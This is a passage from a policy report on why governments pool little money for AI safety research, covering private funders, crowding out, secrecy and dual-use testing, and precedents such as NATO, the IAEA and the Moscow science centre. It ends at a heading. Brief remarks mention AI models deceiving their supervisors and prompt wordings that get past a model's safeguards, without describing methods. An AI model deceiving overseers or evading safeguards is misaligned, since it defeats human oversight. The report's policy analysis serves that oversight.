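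But rules and testing depend on research. A government can require a company to show that its model won't deceive the people supervising it, yet nobody has a fully reliable way to check. A government that requires this will have to accept a weaker test or pay somebody to invent a better one. The Paris signatories came close to acknowledging this when they asked for evaluation methods that keep pace with the models.

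Demand for rules could therefore create demand for research. This happened in medicine, where governments required evidence that drugs are safe, which created a large market for clinical trials. Drug companies pay for most of those trials, however, and governments might expect AI companies to pay for safety research too. Companies would then have an incentive to develop tests that their own models can pass. That is a good reason to fund the research publicly, but governments might still not do so.

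The generous reading fits the evidence better than the idea that governments don't care. A government that did not value AI safety would not spend £66 million a year on an institute. This reading also suggests a more promising way to propose a pooled fund. Ministers who have shown little interest in paying for "alignment research" might pay to develop the tests that their own rules will require. Officials could start with the standards that the British institute is due to present before the Miami summit. If they marked the required checks that nobody can yet do reliably, governments would have a specific list of research to buy.

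## Do labs and philanthropists take the place of governments?

In 2025 one American grantmaker committed about 20 times as much to AI safety as the total pooled funding for it in an average year. Economic theory suggests that governments pay less when private donors pay more. But this probably explains only a small part of the gap, because governments pooled nothing for AI safety even when private money was scarce.

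### Promises and grants

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

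These are commitments, so some of the money will reach researchers years later. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. It probably also includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which mostly measures AI progress and its economic effects. Even if only a third of the 2025 total went to narrowly defined safety research, that would be $117 million, nearly seven times the $17.6 million a year in pooled funding.

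The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised much more than it is known to have granted. OpenAI has described a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, and said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Resilience is broader than safety research and covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models. If each of these four areas got an equal share of the grants, model safety would receive about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project has raised.

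The foundation's other grants have little to do with AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for 163 American community organisations. These may be good uses of the money, but it would be badly wrong to describe the $25 billion as AI safety funding.

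Other private sources are smaller. In 2025, Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. The AI Security Institute also names Schmidt Sciences as an original backer of the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, helped set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The fund began with just over $10 million from companies and philanthropists.

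Adding up recipients' announcements as well would count some money twice. For example, the research non-profit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

The largest unknown is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. None of the leading companies appears to publish an annual figure, and such a figure would be hard to interpret, since work that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Companies' promises are a poor guide to their spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received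 that much.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new non-profit that does mathematical and experimental research on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

Resolution's base funding alone is three times what the Alignment Project has raised. It would pay for about 180 grants of the project's average size, compared with the 60 the project awarded. Resolution will instead bring researchers together in teams and give them AI systems to speed up their work, though it also has a small budget for grants to outsiders.

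Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve another grant, $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A pooled government fund could not work this fast, and probably shouldn't try, since taxpayers can reasonably expect more checks.

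Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. He said then that alignment was among the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Private donors have put money into the problem, but a public institute has lost a senior specialist to Resolution, which they funded. Resolution also pays much more than universities and non-profits normally do. If good researchers are scarce, some of the new money will raise salaries, so a public grant of £450,000 will buy less research.

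Resolution has only one funder so far, a foundation. It hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results, but until then the programme could end if that foundation changed its mind. Even CEPI, which relies heavily on four governments, is less exposed to the loss of a single funder.

### Nvidia's computing

Nvidia has pledged to donate computing to British researchers, which it values at $250 million over five years in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Per year, that is nearly three times the pooled funding for AI safety, but researchers will receive none of it in cash.

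The $250 million value is also Nvidia's own estimate. Nvidia's cloud partners will supply the computing from sites in Britain, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). As of October, Nvidia had not decided which companies would do this or on what terms, and had not said how much each laboratory would get. If Nvidia valued the computing at list prices, its own cost could be much lower.

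It is also unclear how much of the work will be safety research. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that researchers will test autonomous AI agents and look for ways to reduce their risks, which clearly qualifies. But one named beneficiary, the Oxford-led BOLD laboratory, works on AI that can keep learning and adapting. Another, SOFAIR at University College London, develops open AI designs, which might be safer than existing ones or only more capable.

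Nvidia has commercial reasons to help. Some of the research will use Nvidia's own tools for securing AI agents, and the company announced the donation alongside planned investments in five British companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The computing is no less useful to researchers who need it, but Nvidia's customers and products will influence which questions they find easiest to study.

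Nvidia's donation of computing adds to public money rather than replacing it. In June the British government had promised BOLD and SOFAIR up to £60 million over six years. The computing would be of little use without public money to pay the researchers who use it.

### How a gift can leave the total unchanged

Crowding out occurs when one funder's spending reduces another's. The theory builds on the economist Peter Warr's 1983 finding that moving income from one contributor to another does not change how much of a public good they provide together. The person who gains income increases their giving by as much as the other person reduces theirs. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, extended this result and showed that it holds only if nobody loses more income than they were already contributing.

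A private gift can similarly lead a government to spend less of its own money. State A in the five-state example would pay $50 million for safety research if it acted alone. If a philanthropist gives $30 million, A still wants a total of $50 million, so it cuts its own payment to $20 million. Researchers get no extra money, and the philanthropist has in effect given $30 million to A's treasury.

A gift of $70 million, by contrast, raises the budget to $70 million, because A stops paying altogether but can't cut its payment below zero. Of the gift, $50 million replaces A's money and $20 million is extra. Every further private dollar then increases the total by a full dollar. Large private gifts can therefore explain why no state pays alone. But another dollar would still be worth $1.71 to the five states together, so they would still gain from a joint fund.

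Complete crowding out of this kind requires several strong assumptions:

- A cares only about the total and gets no credit or influence from its own payment.
- Private and public research are equally useful to A.
- A knows about the gift before it sets its budget.
- The gift doesn't change A's opinion of what the research is worth.
- A would not spend any of the money it saves on more research.

Most of the assumptions under which private funding would displace government funding are doubtful for AI safety. Ministers like to announce their own programmes, and a government may learn from private research that the problem is more serious than it thought. Officials who don't know what a foundation gave last month can't cut their budget in response.

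### How much crowding out happens in practice?

Most evidence from other fields is about the reverse question, whether government grants reduce private donations. A 2017 review by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 64 cents on average in experiments, but that the average effect in studies of real charities was close to zero. This may be because participants in an experiment can see who has paid what, while most donors to a real charity don't know how large its government grant is.

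Foreign aid for health is a closer comparison, because outside money may replace a government's own spending. Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that governments in poorer countries cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of aid they received. But aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government spending. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) reanalysed the data and found no reliable evidence of a cut once they removed some extreme values. The evidence that health aid crowds out government spending is therefore weak, and it is even weaker when the money goes to independent organisations, as Coefficient Giving's does.

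Private money can also attract public money. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome helped found CEPI, and governments have since supplied about 86% of its funding. Some of those governments might have paid for epidemic vaccines anyway, but the foundations shared the early risk and gave them an organisation to pay into. In England, when charities fund research at a university, the government gives the university extra money to help with overheads that the charities don't cover.

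For AI safety, the most useful evidence is the timing, which makes large-scale crowding out unlikely. Governments had no pooled fund in 2017, when the whole field spent an estimated $9 million, yet they should have paid more then than they do now if private money were the main thing keeping them away. Britain launched the Alignment Project and promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million as Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to triple in 2026. Donors and governments were probably reacting to the same progress in AI, so this doesn't prove that private money attracted public money.

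The Alignment Project's missing second round may be an exception. British officials may have decided that alignment researchers no longer needed their funding because Coefficient Giving was committing so much in 2026. No public explanation supports this, and the project was so small that losing it would explain little of the gap with CEPI.

Crowding out may work more through expectations than through what labs and philanthropists actually spend. Finance ministers are more likely to have heard of OpenAI than of Coefficient Giving, and may assume that AI companies will pay to make their own products safe. That assumption would reduce public spending even if the companies paid very little.

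### What private money cannot replace

The usual argument for public funding is independence, and it is a stronger argument against relying on companies than against relying on philanthropists. The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Obvious flaws in how researchers ran the trials did not explain the difference, but sponsors can influence results by choosing what to study and what to compare it with.

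A foundation avoids much of this problem, but many of the fortunes behind AI safety philanthropy come from technology, and increasingly from AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. A research group that found a serious fault in a leading model might reduce the wealth of its own future donors.

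Paying an investigator's salary does not give a philanthropist the power to make a company open its records. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Redwood has funding from Coefficient Giving, so it does not have to rely on OpenAI for income, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite.

Governments can require access to AI models by law. The European Union's AI law allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The British institute is in a weaker position because it depends on voluntary cooperation. A pooled research fund would also lack the power to demand access, unless its members passed laws that let the researchers it supports use that power.

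Unwelcome results are less of a problem for company-funded research than critics sometimes suggest, at least if the contract protects the researchers' independence. When OpenAI gave $2 million for research on AI and children in November 2026, the researchers kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Such terms protect the current study, but they can't stop a company that dislikes the results from funding someone else next time. Public bodies face political pressure too, but the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it publishes its research, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

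Philanthropists already fund a lot of work without commercial value, so it needs public money less than one might expect. Resolution, for example, hopes to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why it is hard, and no company could sell that evidence. But philanthropists choose their own priorities. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals, and says a shortage of staff is the main limit on its growth. Funding the shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project rejected would take $24 million, which is 7% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August, so a lack of private money cannot be the only reason good work goes unfunded.

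### Should the companies do it themselves?

AI companies have the most advanced models, huge amounts of computing power and many of the best researchers. An outside team may spend months studying a model that its developer has already replaced. Resolution acknowledges part of this disadvantage and plans no large training runs, even with $160 million. Some safety research, such as changing how a company trains its next model, can happen only inside the company.

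Even if AI companies should pay for the risks they create, as polluters should, they need not control the research they fund. A government can require them to pay without letting them choose the researchers or edit the results.

For two decades, drug companies in Italy have paid the national medicines agency 5% of what they spend on promotion. The agency has used part of the money for independent clinical research, including on rare diseases that offer companies little profit. Internationally, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay directly into the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills when a tanker's insurance is not enough. Member governments report who received the oil.

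An equivalent for AI could charge developers a small percentage of their sales. A 0.1% levy would pay for the shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project rejected if sales were $24 billion, and would match CEPI's annual income if they were $340 billion. A levy on sales would miss developers that give their models away, so governments might prefer to charge for the computing used in training, which would cover large open models. But computing is harder to measure than revenue, particularly when a company trains a model abroad.

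Warr's result applies here too. If a company already spends $30 million on safety research and has to pay a $10 million levy, it may cut its own programme to $20 million. Total spending would not rise, although $10 million would move from the company's control to an independent fund. That independence alone could justify the levy. Governments could discourage the cut by requiring a minimum of internal safety work, but they would then have to decide which of a company's projects count as safety.

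Politics is a bigger obstacle than design. Most leading developers are American, and the US government has fought foreign taxes on its technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy by Canada, Britain and a few other countries on AI sales in their own markets would probably meet the same response. Fees for mandatory tests would be easier to defend, because developers of every nationality would pay them in return for a service. American drug companies already pay such fees to their own regulator. The money would have to cover the tests first, but governments could set aside part of it for developing better ones.

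## How far does secrecy prevent pooling?

Secrecy prevents governments from pooling funds for some AI safety work, mainly tests for dangerous abilities and research on companies' unreleased models. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because much alignment research involves no secrets and governments jointly fund secret work in other fields. Contributors have to trust how a fund spends money, but they don't have to see everything its researchers see.

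### Three kinds of secret

State secrets about threats include what intelligence services know about foreign weapons and where a country's power grid is easiest to attack. Safety researchers need this kind of information to assess how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks may require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure.

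Company secrets include a model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), its training data and pre-release test results. Interpretability research on the newest models depends on access to some of these. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that where companies cooperate voluntarily, a government institute that shares too much may lose that access.

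Hazardous findings are results that would help an attacker if published, such as a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Canada's AI safety institute, part of the industry department (ISED), warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that publishing everything about tests of such safeguards would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

One project can involve all three. To test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent, researchers need a defence laboratory's expertise and a company's model, and they may end up with a list of prompts that worked. A study of why training sometimes produces a badly behaved model may involve none of these if a small public model is enough.

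Even without the risk from attackers, testers would have a reason to keep questions private. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then get high scores because they have already seen the questions. The Canadian institute thinks testers can substantially reduce this problem only by withholding a large proportion of their questions. A fund that promised to publish everything would therefore make some of the tests it paid for unreliable.

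### When safety research is dual-use

Research is dual-use when it can be applied to both helpful and harmful ends. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also better at following instructions. A government that shares an improved version of the technique with a rival may therefore help the rival make its models more useful as well as safer.

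Tests for dangerous abilities are dual-use for a different reason. To find the most a model can do, testers try different instructions, tools and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model correctly answers 5 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions when asked plainly, and 60 after the tester finds better instructions. Governments can learn of the danger from the score of 60, but the instructions that produced it would help someone misuse the model.

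Elicitation methods can also improve models in general. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Even a score alone can help anyone trying to build a dangerous system measure their progress. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point attackers towards methods they would not otherwise have considered promising.

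These are good reasons to withhold some results, but weaker reasons not to fund the research. Bucknall and colleagues expect testing to do little to advance AI overall compared with work aimed directly at making models more capable. Other countries can also benefit from a technique they never see, because if it stops an American model from causing a disaster, people in Brazil are safer too. However, other developers can't use a technique that is kept secret.

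### Ranking research by the risk of sharing

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of research by asking whether cooperation between rival states would:

- make the most advanced AI more capable
- help a rival catch up or get ahead
- expose other sensitive information
- give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software

Their ratings run from minimal to moderate.

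| Area | More capable AI | Help to a rival | Exposed information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

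Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly contain what all sides already know. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A rival could hide a flaw in a jointly designed checking tool and later exploit the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

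States can also limit what a check reveals. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. A tool for checking AI could similarly confirm the total computing used in a training run without revealing how the developer trained the model.

The ranking is fairly encouraging because no area rates above moderate, even between rivals, and allies should be able to share more. But the ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the four areas are broad. Infrastructure, for example, includes AI chip clusters, which are easy to misuse, as well as testing software that Britain and Singapore have already made public.

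A bigger limitation for anyone designing a fund is that the four areas do not include alignment or interpretability. Some of that research would probably rate as low as verification. For example, a statistical method for predicting rare failures is of little help in building a better model. A new training method could rate higher, since it might improve the model's performance as well as its behaviour. A fund would therefore have to judge individual projects rather than whole fields.

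Thurnherr sorted the information that the British and American institutes might share with other countries' institutes. The criteria were whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help someone build a more capable system or cause harm. Thurnherr would share testing standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default, and decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and early research results. Thurnherr would normally keep model weights, access to unreleased models and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies out of the institutes' network, though two close allies might still exchange them.

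Thurnherr would keep a company's test results out of the network until the company releases the model, but would consider sharing them afterwards. The two rankings are not independent, because Thurnherr also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

Each new member is another possible source of leaks. If each had, to use an invented figure, a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three members and about 18% with ten, the number in the international network of institutes. A fund might therefore admit many governments to its open work and only a few to its sensitive work.

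### From safety to security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, the government told Parliament ten days later that the institute's research on AI models "will be shared with our allies".

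In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). State secrets and hazardous findings are most common in these subjects.

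The international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, but replaced it with measurement, evaluation and science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes a narrower role than the network's founding statement, which, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), suggested that members might coordinate research and share resources as well as tests.

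Security language may make it easier to raise money at home, but the evidence is weak. Britain's October 2026 plan put the institute's extra £120 million in a package of security programmes. But ministers had just seen AI agents break into real computer systems, which would have been a reason to spend more whatever the institute was called. Britain had already committed £100 million to the institute's predecessor in 2023, when officials still spoke mainly of safety. In the United States, the Associated Press was still describing the centre as "tiny" in November 2026.

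The effect on sharing differs between the two countries. Five months after Britain renamed the institute, it launched the Alignment Project with a worldwide call for proposals, so the security label did not stop it from pooling money for open work.

The United States has become more secretive. By November 2026 its centre had been renamed for a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

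In August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Other governments can't easily pay to improve tests without knowing what the tests measure.

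Even so, the American position is not completely closed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre. Its publication is significant because one would expect a lot of secrecy in chemistry.

The United States also belongs to the international network, which completed its first joint guide for outside testers in 2026. The guide builds on an American one and includes general advice on elicitation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Institutes can evidently teach good testing without publishing the instructions that worked on a particular model.

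### Paying jointly for secret work

NATO pools far more money than any fund discussed so far, although much of what it does is secret. Its common budgets came to about €4.6 billion ($5 billion) in 2025, more than 14 times what CEPI raises in a year. Members pay agreed shares based on national income, and the money goes to headquarters, communications, airfields and other shared facilities.

NATO sorts its classified documents by sensitivity, and each government vets its own officials and contractors before they can see the more sensitive ones. Even an official with the right clearance may see information only if their job requires it. The country that supplied a secret also decides whether NATO may share it outside the alliance.

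Smaller groups of members also pay for some projects. Fifteen members bought a fleet of surveillance drones, and the whole alliance helps support the fleet and can use the intelligence it gathers. An AI safety fund could similarly have one account for open research and another, with fewer members and vetted staff, for dangerous tests.

NATO's system has failed before. Herman Simm, an Estonian official whose job included protecting NATO secrets, spied for Russia and was imprisoned in 2009. The alliance kept pooling money, but its members have promised to defend one another and have had decades to build trust. The international network of AI institutes has existed only since 2024, and some members, such as Kenya and Singapore, are not in NATO.

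The IAEA shares sensitive information among a much wider group. About 145 countries take part in its database on lost, stolen and smuggled nuclear and radioactive material. If customs officers find a stolen radioactive source, their government's contact point can send a report to the agency, which shares it with contact points elsewhere. The public sees mainly summary figures. The IAEA lists China and the United States among the 2024 donors to the fund that supports its nuclear security work, which includes the database.

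A database of AI incidents could work the same way. Governments would quickly learn which kind of system had failed and how to protect themselves, while the public would get a less detailed account. But reporting to the IAEA's database is voluntary, so a government can leave out an embarrassing case. An AI database would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because companies hold most of the evidence.

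CEPI leaves dangerous material with the laboratories it funds. Researchers can work with live Bundibugyo virus only in laboratories with the highest level of protection, and CEPI makes biosafety and biosecurity standards a condition of its awards. Its investors don't need a sample of the virus to judge whether a vaccine trial succeeded. Similarly, contributors to an AI safety fund wouldn't need a model's weights to judge whether a new method of finding hidden faults had worked.

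### What could governments pool?

Governments could openly pool money for most research on the theory of alignment, statistical methods for rare failures, verification, testing software and the general science of testing. Many of these projects can use public models. A fund would still need a reviewer to check results before publication, because a harmless-looking project occasionally produces a hazardous finding. The 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down came through a public call, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason they were not funded.

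Tests of whether AI models can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks are better suited to a group of allies, as are collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Alignment Project's three governments already share secrets with the United States and New Zealand through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. They could therefore start a restricted account without building a new system for vetting staff and protecting documents.

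Allies could also divide a set of test questions among their institutes. If five institutes each wrote and kept 200 questions, they could run all 1,000 on a model and exchange only the scores. A leak at one institute would expose a fifth of the questions. The other 800 would stay out of later models' training data, and the institutes could compare scores on leaked and unleaked questions to see whether the leak had distorted the results. A company would still have to let all five test its model, perhaps in a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the company and the weights from the testers.

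Governments could hardly pool research on model weights, companies' training methods, unrepaired weaknesses in power grids or raw intelligence. A few close allies might exchange some of this information, but companies and security services would have good reason not to share it with a fund that has many members. Such a fund could still pay independent researchers to work inside a company or a government laboratory and publish their methods and general findings. Their contracts would need to limit what the host could remove before publication, because a company could otherwise call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

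## Should a pooled fund include China and other rivals?

China and Russia already pay into some of the same funds as the United States. Chinese developers could use published AI safety research without China joining the fund that paid for it, so whether China should join depends on what else its membership would add. For now, it would probably be better to have a fund among allies that publishes its work, plus a short research agenda that China and other countries agree on together and pay for separately.

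### Rivals already share some funds

China, Russia and Pakistan all gave to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund between 2020 and 2024, according to the agency. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the IAEA doesn't say in which years Russia contributed. China was also a founding contributor to the Pandemic Fund, which does not list Russia as a donor.

China does not appear among CEPI's investors, and neither side seems to have explained why. One possible reason is that CEPI pays for research, which is worth more to competitors than training courses are. Chinese state-owned companies make their own vaccines and may see little reason to help fund rival products. Another possible reason is that CEPI is a separate Norwegian association, whereas the IAEA and the World Bank, which China already belonged to, host the other two funds. Three funds are too few to tell which difference matters more.

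Chinese developers have had access to CEPI's money even though China has stayed out of the coalition. In 2020, CEPI promised up to $328 million to Clover Biopharmaceuticals, a company in Chengdu, for a COVID-19 vaccine.

The United States and China have also shared research in other fields. Their national science foundations have both belonged to the Belmont Forum, and both countries are helping to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Research seems easiest to share when nobody expects the results to bring an early commercial or military advantage, and some AI safety research meets that condition.

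### The science centre in Moscow

The most relevant precedent is the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Western governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the plan in February 1992. Germany's early interest brought in the European Union, and Japan also joined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*.

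The four parties signed an agreement that November. Russia's parliament had not ratified it, so they brought it into force provisionally in March 1994, as NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* explains.

The United States, the EU and Japan funded the centre's projects, and Canada, Norway and South Korea later did too. Russia and six other former Soviet republics were recipients, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A team at a Russian institute would propose a civilian project and get its government's consent. The funders then chose which projects to support, and the centre paid the scientists and monitored their work. This arrangement was looser than CEPI's common budget and fairly close to how the Alignment Project works.

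By 2010 the centre had allocated $836 million, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). That is about $50 million a year, nearly three times the current average for pooled AI safety research, even before adjusting for inflation. The *Russian Federation FactSheet* (2022) from DTRA, an American defence agency, gives a higher figure of about $1.5 billion for the member states' funding to reduce weapons threats in Russia. That total probably includes later years and American defence projects that used the centre as their legal framework.

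The centre gave tens of thousands of weapons experts a chance to do civilian research, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin quits 1bln aid for weapons program*, but that figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have worked for a hostile government. The best evidence comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to. The grants may have caused some of this difference, but the scientists who applied for them may already have been friendlier to the West.

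In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed an order withdrawing Russia from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), without giving a reason. Russian security agencies had long worried that the centre exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Officials also disliked its tax-free status and thought its job in Russia was done, since most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and Russia was spending more on science. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

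The centre's work in Russia ended because Russia no longer needed the money enough to put up with foreigners inspecting its laboratories. Russia's seizure of Crimea was not the cause, since Medvedev had signed the order more than three years earlier. China has never needed foreign salaries for its AI researchers, so a fund would have to offer it something else, such as influence over which problems get studied.

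Members other than rivals also leave. In January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the ISTC's sister centre in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents at talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two countries held their first AI dialogue around the same time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

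Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate summaries of what they had agreed. The AI part of the Chinese summary is three sentences long. It is the seventh of eight items, just above the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The terms are:

- a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"
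- another exchange in November 2026
- a communication channel between the two governments for AI incidents

The American version is almost the same as the Chinese one, but uses "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers, instead of "AI". It doesn't define an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Neither summary mentions joint research or money.

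It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it on 24 November as planned for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had also named pre-release checks as a likely topic. Both countries would need better tests for these checks, so developing such tests is the most natural opening for joint research.

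After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the two governments can make narrow agreements on safety while the competition between them gets worse.

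The United States and China remain far apart on international rules for AI. They took opposite positions at the UN Security Council in September, where the United States warned against global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In Shenzhen, Trump said regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization but has not published a budget for it. China's support for cooperation may be sincere, but it has required little of China so far.

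The US and Chinese governments also accuse or restrict each other. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The dispute is largely about distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

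### The case for including China

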